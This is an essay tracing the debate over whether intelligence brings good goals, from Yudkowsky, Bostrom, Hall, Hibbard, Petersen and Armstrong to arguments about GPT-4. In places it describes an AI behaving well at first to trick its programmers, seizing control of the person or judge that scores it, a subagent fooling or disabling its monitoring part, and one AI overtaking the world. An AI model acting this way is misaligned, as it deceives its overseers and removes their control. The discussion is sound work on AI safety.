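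The species is about to build a self-improving AI. A few relativists warn that it might prefer heaps of 8, but nearly everyone else finds this ridiculous. They believe a mind with a brain the size of a planet would see at once which heaps are correct. If the ancient leader had built an AI to make heaps of 91, they argue, it would have noticed the mistake once it became smart enough and rewritten its own goal. They add that smarter civilizations have always made better heaps, while the species' ape-like cousins manage only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, and fish make none.

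One reader objected that a superintelligence would easily spot the prime numbers, so if its makers programmed it to build "correct" heaps, it would never build one of 8. He thought that anyone who programs an AI able to communicate with people will naturally give it a morality like their own. He was right that the AI would spot the primes, but the leader's AI would too, and it could tell anyone who asked which heaps were correct and still build heaps of 91. He assumed that the makers had already got the AI to care about what they mean by "correct".

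Another reader thought the story implied that the relativists were right. But whether a number is prime is an objective fact, and 91 was the wrong size before anyone suspected it. The species has made progress in working out which heaps are correct. Its members' mistake is to believe that any mind that knows the answer will care about it.

### What moral realism leaves out

Moral realism is the view that some moral statements are true regardless of what anyone wants. If it is correct, a superintelligence devoted to paperclips may be missing something important about the world, or may know it and not care. Häggström points out that for realism to make such a machine change its goal, two further claims must be true: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths, and any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. He calls all three claims together the "Moral Realism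 Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each of them, and Häggström is skeptical of the combination but does not rule it out.

To see how much the extra claims matter, suppose that someone thinks realism is 60% likely. If it is true, they give a 70% chance that every superintelligence could discover the moral truths, and if so, a 20% chance that knowing them would be enough to control what it does. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 8%. (The numbers are invented, and a committed realist would choose higher ones.)

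Motivational internalism would supply part of what is missing, because it ties every sincere moral judgment to at least some motive. In the toddler example, an internalist would say that a mind that does nothing about fuzzle actions does not really believe that anything is fuzzle. But as with Bostrom's paperclip machine, somebody could build a mind that makes no moral judgments of its own and only predicts other people's.

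The realist hope has recent defenders. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical ones are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. An AI that is "a genuine moral agent" would then follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. This argument depends on the AI being a moral agent, and people could build a superintelligence that is not one. Even a machine that is a moral agent might know what morality requires and do something else. The same paper observes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, which is why it makes sense to blame them.

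Even the full Tall Order might not be good for humans. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a true morality that demands as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have reason to rearrange all matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

### Hall's case that smarter means better

The pebble sorters' belief that smarter minds make better heaps resembles one that J. Storrs Hall had defended for years. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) compared moral codes to languages. Evolution gave people brains that readily learn such codes, and the codes also evolve. Two traders may each be tempted to cheat, but a group whose members keep their promises will do better than a group of cheats, so its rules spread. Hall thought that people often follow rules without understanding why they work, and that "the codes are smarter than the people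 are". He argued that once machines are as smart as people, they will see why creatures like themselves need morality and will thank people for giving them a conscience.

Hall expanded the case in "The Age of Virtuous Machines", a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He pointed out that human genes have hardly changed in forty thousand years, yet people who once lived in tribes of a few hundred, more or less constantly at war, now live mostly at peace in societies that span continents. He concluded that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter". He also noted that criminals tend to have lower IQs, and that honesty is beneficial in the long run. World Bank figures attribute about 80% of the wealth of rich countries to intangibles such as education and the rule of law. He argued that an AI that might live forever would have every reason to think about the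 long run, and could never count on dying before somebody discovered what it had done. It could also read all of moral philosophy and game theory, and would have none of the sexual jealousy or craving for status that evolution gave humans.

Hall's argument is stronger than the pebble sorters' because he explains why intelligence and good conduct might go together. But his historical evidence comes from a single species, and by his own account the genetic basis of its moral sense stayed the same throughout. People who already cared about others learned more about how to live together, so we can infer little from their history about how learning would affect a mind that cared only about paperclips.

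Hall also looked for traits that an AI would keep however often it rewrote itself, which he called invariants. He suggested, for example, an understanding of economics and the ability to give others a guarantee they can trust. He developed the idea in a December 2006 lecture, where he argued that a longer planning horizon is nearly always an improvement, because early chess programs that looked only a few moves ahead would take a pawn with the queen and then lose the queen. He said the love of knowledge would last too, because it is good for the machine "in terms of any of the goals that it has".

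That is a good reason to expect such traits to last, but like curiosity, they are useful for bad goals as well as good ones. A paperclip machine would value a reputation for keeping its word only until breaking its word produced more paperclips.

Much therefore depends on whether honesty and cooperation would continue to benefit AIs. In Hall's example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while a neighbor, Joe, can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and trades 12 of them for the 8 doohickeys Joe makes. Making the remaining 52 widgets and the 8 doohickeys alone would have taken 8.5 hours, so the trade saves the skilled worker half an hour. Joe gets 12 widgets for eight hours of work instead of 12. On this basis, Hall expected AIs to keep trading with people, however productive the AIs became.

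The example compares trading with Joe to leaving him alone, but a powerful machine could also take what he has. Suppose the land and energy that support Joe could instead run a second copy of the machine. Trading saves the machine half an hour, enough to make 4 more widgets, while the copy would make 64 a day. Hall knew about this problem, and listed among the bad news that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, which could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favors. His argument works best for a community of AIs of roughly equal strength that can punish one another. Those AIs have a reason to behave well whatever their final goals are, so the argument weakens the default claim more than the no-correction claim.

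The AI researcher Peter Voss raised a different objection soon after the 2000 essay, in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*. He complained that Hall judges moral codes by how well they help a group thrive and spread, without justifying this as the goal. This matters because a community of machines could get rid of humans and still thrive by Hall's standard.

Hall did not want to leave machines to find morality by themselves. He thought they would eventually, but only after many AI societies had destroyed themselves by fighting, and, as he put it, "personally I don't want to wait". In 2007 he wrote that an AI without a conscience would be a "superhuman psychopath", and that somebody would almost certainly build one, probably within two decades. He therefore accepted the possibility claim and agreed with Yudkowsky that people should build in good motives from the start.

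### Whether a mind that reflects would keep its goal

In Hall's account, machines have reasons to behave well whatever they want. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine would keep wanting something senseless. They consider four answers that a defender of the independence claim might give: a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, it could but wouldn't, it would reflect but never change them, or it would change them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon think the human example counts against all four. Anyone who defines a superintelligence as a mind that far exceeds human abilities has to explain why it would lack the human ability to revise its goals.

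Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an AI whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI imagine it reasoning that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or improve its chances by killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never think that killing everyone is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. If it can think of anything relevant, it seems arbitrary that it would not think about ethics.

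Häggström answers that the AI could have all these thoughts, but that having a thought is different from accepting it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing everyone is bad" is also false when killing everyone doesn't reduce the AI's wins. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "leaves less pleasure and more suffering in the world", the AI may well agree that killing everyone is bad and then do it anyway, because it is trying to win at Go. As in the toddler example, the AI has the belief but no process that acts on it.

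He rules out the first of the four answers because a mind unable to reflect on its goals would not be superintelligent, and the last because an AI's goal is by definition whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often an AI would reflect on its goal, but expects it nearly always to keep that goal, for the reason Bostrom gave. The thinking that makes the AI dangerous and the thinking it does about ethics both serve the goal of winning, so in his view the case for AI risk needs only the instrumental notion of intelligence.

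Häggström admits that his reply has a weak point. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal, he said that a machine that did so must have had a different final goal all along, something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what the critics doubt. Häggström thinks humans are more flexible only because they are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any. If he is right, the most general intelligence known when he wrote had no clear final goal to protect. His reply works for machines that do have one, and how many will depends on how people build them.

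*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the separation of intelligence from goals more directly. It calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between the abilities an agent uses to reach its goals and the values by which it chooses them. The paper traces this assumption to classical decision theory, which treats what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables. That is a fair warning against treating a convenient piece of mathematics as a discovery about minds. But Yudkowsky's argument does not require a machine's knowledge and values to be separate. Even if they were thoroughly mixed, whether a moral argument persuaded the machine would still depend on its design.

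Häggström also describes a middle position, which he takes from Stuart Armstrong. He imagines an AI's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the AI revises itself. If the independence claim is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere in that space. If the Tall Order is right, every path ends at the one true morality. In the middle position, there might be a limited number of stopping points, some good for humans and some not. Designers would then have less freedom to choose an AI's goal, and would have to find the good stopping points and start the AI close enough to one.

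### Machines that have to learn what they want

The philosopher Steve Petersen gives a reason why a superintelligence might not be able to avoid thinking about ethics. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) begins with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. A definition would have to settle whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long, clips that snap as soon as anyone uses them, and clips in a computer simulation. It would also have to settle whether to count clips that can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so a machine with a goal of any complexity will have to learn the details. Petersen argues that learning about a final goal amounts to reasoning about it.

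Petersen recognizes a problem, which he traces to Hume. To learn that one version of a goal is better than another, the machine needs a standard, and that standard would then seem to be its real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, because he thinks it is too formal to be a goal. People who want to be happy but don't know what that involves try out more specific aims, and keep those that fit best with each other and with what they believe about the world. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, we think he has learned something. Petersen doubts there is a sharp line between finding a better means to happiness and finding out what one really wants.

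Petersen's argument from coherence to ethics starts with an agent's attitude to its own future. The philosopher Sharon Street described a woman called Hortense who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books painful operations for Tuesdays to save on anesthetic, although she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks a coherent agent would cooperate with its future self instead. But a program can copy itself, merge with others and rewrite itself, so for a machine there is no sharp difference between a future self and a descendant, or between its past self and its designers. It should therefore treat its designers' purposes as a guide to its own, and make paperclips that people can use. The designers' purposes are connected to other people's in the same way, and a machine that tried to fit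 everybody's goals together would be doing something very close to ethics.

The argument has gaps. Petersen takes from Bostrom the idea that a series of programs is united by the goal they pass on. That gives a paperclip machine a reason to help copies that want paperclips, but no reason to help a person who doesn't. Petersen replies that while the machine is still working out its goal, it is not yet settled whose goals it shares. But if the machine settles on a goal before it has taken other people's purposes into account, coherence will only make it pursue that goal more consistently. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. A machine could also agree that there is no deep difference between itself and others without having any process that turns this belief into concern for them.

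Petersen concluded that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, but gave this conclusion a probability of about 30%. He thought each claim in his argument was plausible, but that they were much less likely to all be true. For example, six independent claims with an 82% chance each have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also conceded that the argument doesn't cover goals too simple to need learning. Someone might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, much as one of Yudkowsky's readers had suggested doing with a piece of bent steel wire. If a machine with that goal could become superintelligent, Petersen wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble".

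## 2001 to 2009: why the claim was taken to mean that safety must be engineered

Even if intelligence does not bring good goals with it, a superintelligence might still turn out to have them. Its builders could be lucky, or good goals could be so common that most teams would end up with one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded instead that somebody would have to design good goals into the machine on purpose. The independence claim alone doesn't imply that. With the missing premises filled in, their argument runs like this:

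1. Intelligence neither supplies good final goals nor corrects bad ones.
2. A superintelligence will be powerful enough for its goals to decide what happens to humanity.
3. It will keep those goals.
4. Only a small share of possible goals would lead to a future that people could accept.
5. Ordinary development, in which builders aim for a machine that works, will not hit that small target.
6. So the future will be acceptable only if somebody deliberately gives the machine an acceptable goal.

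Nobody stated the argument in this form at the time, and the premises come from different texts. Good and Vinge had argued that superhuman machines would soon leave people far behind, and Bostrom built on this in 2003. Yudkowsky defended the premise about power in a long debate with Robin Hanson in late 2008. If that premise is false, a bad goal does limited harm, as with a chess program that tries to lose.

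The premise that the machine will keep its goals comes from Bostrom's 2003 argument that an agent judges any change to itself by the goals it already has. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) lists keeping one's goals among the drives that agents with very different goals would share. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post of December 2008, Yudkowsky expected a carelessly built AI to rewrite itself haphazardly at first, so that its values might drift, and to fix them permanently only once it was clever enough to change itself reliably. He accepted some of what Goertzel had said about drift, but it didn't make him more hopeful, because the AI would end up protecting whatever values the drift had left it with.

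Most of what Yudkowsky wrote on the subject between 2004 and 2009 is about the small target and why ordinary development would miss it.

### A wish granted literally

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that can reset time after an outcome, with a probability the user sets for each outcome. If the user sets 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times in 100. The pump has no mind and doesn't understand English.

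The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is trapped inside. The user gives the pump a photo of her and sets it to favor outcomes in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and steers away from any future in which somebody presses that button, but a burning beam falls on the user as they reach for it.

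An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let *p* be an outcome's probability without the pump and *a* the chance that the pump keeps it. With the pump, each outcome's probability is proportional to *p* × *a*. Suppose the user makes *a* ten times larger for every extra 10 meters. Only the ratios matter, so we can scale *a* to equal 1 for an ordinary rescue.

| Outcome | Distance from center | *p* | Relative *a* | *p* × *a* |
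|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 10 m | about 80% | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Somebody carries her out | 30 m | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| An explosion throws her out | 150 m | 1 in a million | 10¹² | 1,000,000 |

Without the pump, a rescue is 200,000 times as likely as an explosion, but with it, an explosion is five million times as likely as a rescue. If *a* instead grew tenfold only every 100 meters, the pump would raise the chance of a rescue from 20% to about 28%, and the chance of an explosion would still be only about 1 in 44,000. The small-target premise therefore depends on the premise about power, because the same badly chosen measure is mildly useful in a weak device and lethal in a strong one.

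The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a second-story window and break her neck. Each patch rules out one disaster that somebody has thought of. Yudkowsky compared this to programming arithmetic by entering one sum at a time. People don't notice how many plans they are ruling out, because the awful ones never occur to them. He gave the example of some early biologists who expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism.

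The child wants the mother to be unburned and not traumatized, as well as alive and outside the building. The child would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but probably not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He thought the full list of such judgments was finite but very long.

He considered one short wish safe: "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." But it works only with a genie that already shares the wisher's values, so the complexity is in the genie instead of the wish. The example is a strong argument against giving a powerful optimizer a simple physical measure to maximize, but it gives little indication of how hard it would be to build a genie that needs no instructions.

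### Losing one value out of many

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had also argued against giving an AI a list of only the most important values. People often proposed a few great moral principles, but he pointed out that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. He pictured what people value as a sum of components, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and so on. Even if ten commandments somehow captured the first ten components, an AI following them would act "in total disregard" of the eleventh and all the others, perhaps keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty.

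How much would be lost depends on how the components combine. Suppose there are 245 of them, all equally important, and a machine has 100 units of resources to share out. Suppose also that each component contributes the square root of what it receives. A machine that knows about all 245 spreads the resources evenly and achieves

$$245 \times \sqrt{100/245} = \sqrt{245 \times 100} \approx 156.5$$

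A machine that knows only ten of the components achieves √(10 × 100) ≈ 31.6, about 20% as much as one that knows them all, and a machine that misses a single component loses only 0.2%. But if the contributions are multiplied instead of added, the total is zero whenever the machine gives nothing to even one component.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) defends something like the second picture. He asked readers to imagine a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he admitted he didn't know whether such a mind was possible. In each case, one omission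 makes the future nearly worthless. He later compared this to dialing nine of the ten digits of a phone number, which doesn't connect the caller to somebody 90% similar.

He thought more than one omission could be fatal on its own, but not that all would be: "Not every single blow will shatter all value." He also had no objection to a future full of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits. He expected such a future if things went right, but thought it would come about only if somebody valued variety and novelty enough to create it.

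One reply is that any successful mind would need something like boredom. Yudkowsky answered that a mind needs to explore, but only while exploring is likely to find something better. After that, most goals are best served by repeating the best option found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

These examples make it plausible that some values multiply together. They don't show how many do, and Yudkowsky said that the full defense would take three quarters of everything he had posted on the blog. The examples also all involve a single mind that remakes the whole future to fit its own values. If many people and machines with different values shared the future, the ones that wanted variety could still create some.

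### Hibbard's machines that love people

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines could learn values from examples, so that nobody would have to list them by hand. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them. Hibbard wanted the "primary, innate emotion" of these later machines to be unconditional love for all humans.

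Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine just as well. He argued that the machine would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would come to connect human happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He compared this to a baby, who starts out loving its mother for warmth and milk and later develops a much richer love. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

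By 2004, the example had changed from mannequins to smiling faces, and in the 2006 draft of his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He supported the point with a story about the US Army that he said might not be true. In the story, researchers used 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone to train a neural network to spot the tanks. The network then classified another 100 photos perfectly, but failed in the Pentagon's tests. All the tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

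Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a network like the army's, and argued that any superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from putting them in the right category. A superintelligence would easily see that a molecular smiley differs from a human smile, but it might still count both as smiles, because nothing in its training examples ruled that out. No label inside a picture marks it as a good example. Somebody who wanted a weather detector could have used the same photos and complained that the network had learned to detect tanks instead.

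Many rules fit the same training examples, as with the network that learned to add. A machine won't necessarily end up with a bad rule, but which one it ends up with depends on how it learns, and more intelligence doesn't change which rule the teacher intended.

Hibbard had already revised his plan in 2004 to use two kinds of learning at once. The first would keep updating the machine's idea of who is human and who is happy, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. The second would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for human happiness as the first currently recognized it. During the argument in 2006, Hibbard repudiated the earlier hard-wired version and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger one. In this version, the machine would count death as the worst possible unhappiness, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people. It would also average happiness across people, so that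 it gained nothing by changing their number, and give extra weight to the unhappy.

Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference" between the two plans, because a machine rewarded for agreement can fill space with tiny loudspeakers that say yes. In his last reply, Hibbard said that people agree very widely about what counts as human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn their categories. He didn't think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so he considered "more likely" about the best anyone could do.

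Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could learn what people mean by happiness, but his machine's values depend on what its reward actually measures, which could be the opinions people freely hold or just the signals they produce. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments under *Magical Categories*, his August 2008 post about the exchange. A machine that understands that smiles are different from happiness will still pursue smiles if those are what it values. One reader added that the machine could make far more smiles later than it could get by pleasing its programmers, so it would have every reason to behave well at first to trick them.

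The two sides repeated the argument for years. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard said that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, agreed, but said that being able to learn them doesn't give a machine the motive to act on them. Richard Loosemore, whose *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* also discusses the smiley faces, thought that a machine confused enough to read "maximize human pleasure" so perversely could never have become powerful. That would be a good reply if the machine were trying to interpret an instruction, but a machine that values smiles can pursue them without misinterpreting anything.

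### One process and a proposed goal

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that building a safe superintelligence isn't hopeless, even if most goals are bad and examples alone can't pick out a good one. Nobody has a method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do, or even whether it multiplies two numbers correctly, but engineers still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, the builders of a superintelligence need to find only one powerful optimization process whose good effects they can show in advance, and they can do this without knowing what goals AIs in general will have.

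He distinguished two kinds of failure. Builders might make what they intended and find that it was a bad thing to want, or they might write code that didn't do what they thought it did, even though the machine ran it exactly as written. He put the smiley faces in the second group.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should aim for. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. The AI would work out a similar volition for all of humanity, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". It would also account for how people would change as they talked to each other and became more like the people they wanted to be.

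The AI would act only where these wishes agreed, and a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would leave the matter to a programmer or shut down safely. Yudkowsky meant the scheme as a starting point that could replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes called for something else. He complained that nobody who proposed four great moral principles had asked what would happen if the principles were wrong.

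This answers the small-target premise by pointing at human values instead of listing them. It leaves much open, including how an AI would extrapolate people's wishes and whether those wishes would agree on much. Yudkowsky said he might scrap the idea in 2005, and noted in the text that parts of it had become obsolete within two days. By June 2006 he couldn't think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory he had rederived himself.

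He thought the hardest part was finding a framework in which the chosen goal would not automatically wipe out humanity. His examples were a machine that stores ever larger numbers in its own reward counter, and one that learns to make people smile and covers the solar system with smiley faces. He considered choosing something nice for the machine to do moderately difficult, and keeping a well-specified goal stable while the machine rewrote itself "relatively straightforward" in theory.

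### Goertzel and Hanson

Goertzel accepted much of this. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and Muehlhauser agreed that human-level AI was a potential existential risk and that a good outcome would take careful effort. He rejected the conclusion that an AI built without a proven design for friendliness would very probably destroy humanity. In 2010 he called this the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea" and complained that nobody there had written down a rigorous argument for it. He didn't dispute that a mind picked at random would probably be indifferent to people, but he argued that researchers would teach an AI and live alongside it, not pick one at random. He also doubted that human values were fragile, since they had changed a great deal over history and taken many forms.

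Goertzel's objection about random minds challenges the premise that ordinary development will miss human values. The objection is fair because *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* and *Value is Fragile* describe those values but say hardly anything about how people would try to give them to a machine. Although *Magical Categories* discusses teaching by example, it shows only that such teaching can go wrong. However, Goertzel had no evidence that teaching would work on a machine unlike a child, and the changes in human values occurred in minds that shared the same basic drives throughout.

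Hanson disputed the premise about power. In late 2008, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a small team's machine might do this, perhaps within weeks or less. Hanson thought it very unlikely. He argued that farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously, but no single farm or factory took over the world, because ideas leaked and others copied them. He expected the same with AI, and suggested that anyone afraid of one competitor's goals should work to keep any competitor from getting far ahead.

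If Hanson is right, no machine's final goal alone decides the outcome, and people can rely partly on the methods they already use with each other. In 2009 he compared living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees mostly care that the locals obey laws that protect retirees' property, and don't need the locals to share their values. If robots obeyed such laws, a small mistake in one machine's goals would be much less dangerous. But the laws wouldn't help if all the machines had bad goals and found it worthwhile to change the laws together. Hall's argument from trade has the same weakness.

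### Whether language models count against these texts

The argument about whether a machine could learn human values returned when language models began to answer moral questions sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (October 2023) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute) more optimistic. GPT-4 usually does what people mean, not just what they type. It can also say which outcomes are good or bad about as reliably as an average person.

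Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had described two hard problems. The first was to write down a function that scores outcomes as people would, and the second was to get an AI to care about maximizing it. He thought GPT-4 had brought the scoring function within reach, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good. His evidence included a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because it takes an order to fill a cauldron too literally. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. Barnett did not say that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he did not think MIRI had ever said that a superintelligence would fail to understand them.

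Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the difficulty was getting something into an AI's preferences, and that complex values make this harder because there is more to get in. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful but don't solve the main problem. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that people were misrepresenting the essay. He wrote that it was about the complexity of human values and that its central example wasn't an AI. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was denying.

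The original texts support Yudkowsky on what a superintelligence would know. In 2003 he expected Hibbard's machine to behave well until it calculated that it could beat people, which would require it to understand them. In 2006 he agreed that the machine could tell smileys from smiles. *Value is Fragile* is about what a mind values, and he wrote there that human values won't "appear from nowhere to rebuke and revoke" a paperclip machine's utility function. Bostrom had made the same distinction between knowing and wanting in 2003.

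But Barnett is right that specifying the goal was also thought to be hard. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories like "good". He thought this would require more than learning from examples that people have labeled. The post also refers readers to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* for the difficulty of describing a concept directly. So although the Outcome Pump in that earlier post is not an AI, Yudkowsky applied the post's lesson to AI within a year of publishing it.

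Much of the disagreement is about timing. In 2010 a reader wrote that controlling the earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." If that had been true, no machine would have understood people until it was almost too late to use one. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. A later reviewer of Barnett's post wrote that people in 2007 had thought there was no safe way to extract even approximate human values, because only a superintelligence could do it and it would kill them.

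Whether the early arrival helps depends on what builders can do with such a model. A reader summed up Barnett's idea as short code that asks GPT what's good, so that the AI's goal no longer has to contain all of human morality. A critic replied that the instruction "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short. Other readers objected that a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while builders could make a language model part of the AI itself.

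Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a scoring function has to exist somewhere as a physical thing. If it is a person pressing a button, a powerful AI can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought people could stay in control of the scoring because judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it, and because other AI tools could help them judge. This is close to Hibbard's 2004 plan, but with a much better judge of what people want. Yudkowsky also made much the same objection as before, that a machine rewarded for a good score can get one by taking control of the judge.

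## 2010 to 2026: how the claim was named, narrowed and tested

In 2012 Bostrom named the independence claim the orthogonality thesis and worded it more carefully. In 2003 he had called a superintelligence that wants only paperclips "perfectly possible", and in 2008 Yudkowsky had written that almost any consistent property belongs to some possible mind. The thesis applies the same idea to intelligence and final goals, but Bostrom claimed only that "more or less" every pairing of the two is possible. The qualifier allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

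Bostrom also dropped the "general wisdom" he had required of a superintelligence in 2003, and now defined intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it irrational not to care about pain on any future Tuesday. Bostrom took no side on that, because an agent with this indifference could still be an excellent planner.

The thesis could also hold if Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as the belief that killing is wrong, motivate an agent by themselves. Bostrom described three possibilities. An agent might have stronger desires that override such beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent and never form them. Or engineers might build a system with nothing in it that resembles a human belief or desire, much like the optimization process that Yudkowsky had pictured around 2002. Bostrom did not show that any of these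 is real, but a critic who uses motivating beliefs against the thesis has to rule out all three.

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that an agent would "generally" be irrational to change its top goal. His 2012 paper describes some exceptions. If others can inspect a machine's goals, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that they trust it enough to trade with it. It might also delete part of its goal if storing that part would use more resources than it was worth.

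In a footnote, Bostrom warned that a possible combination of intelligence and final goals may not be easy to build, even for people who know how to make a machine intelligent. He applied this warning to goals that respect humans. He also wrote that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The claim that such combinations are possible does not support this claim about their difficulty.

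### From ideal agents to machines people could build

In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Armstrong conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants above all to be less efficient is unlikely to become intelligent. He set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

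Yudkowsky had relied on the number of possible minds, but Armstrong tried to describe the machines themselves. He imagined giving a goal to an agent like AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and asking it to design a machine that has the same goal and could exist in the real world. The best design would be the intelligent machine he was looking for. But if wanting paperclips made real machines stupid, even the best design would be stupid. Armstrong replied that anyone who believes this must also believe that a rich human society, highly motivated to make paperclips, could not design an intelligent machine that wants to make them.

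A society that makes paperclips under threat wants them only as a means of avoiding the threat, so Armstrong suggested building the threat into the machine. One part of the program would measure progress toward the goal and erase the second part if progress stopped. The second part would be intelligent and want above all to survive. This might work at a human level of intelligence, since threatening people's lives doesn't make them less able. But if the second part were much more intelligent than that, it would have every reason to fool or disable the first.

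Armstrong's best argument about superintelligence uses an oracle, an AI that only answers questions accurately. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The human-level AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each plan and choose the one that yields the most paperclips, so the pair would act like a superintelligence with that goal. The greenhouse program has the same structure. The pair might fall short if the human-level AI never came up with the best plans, unless the oracle could suggest some. A critic who rejects the argument altogether has to claim that nobody could build such an oracle or connect it to a goal of their choice.

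Armstrong wrote that his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but don't prove it. He thought its relevance for designers was "mainly limited to a warning" that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

### Possible and typical combinations

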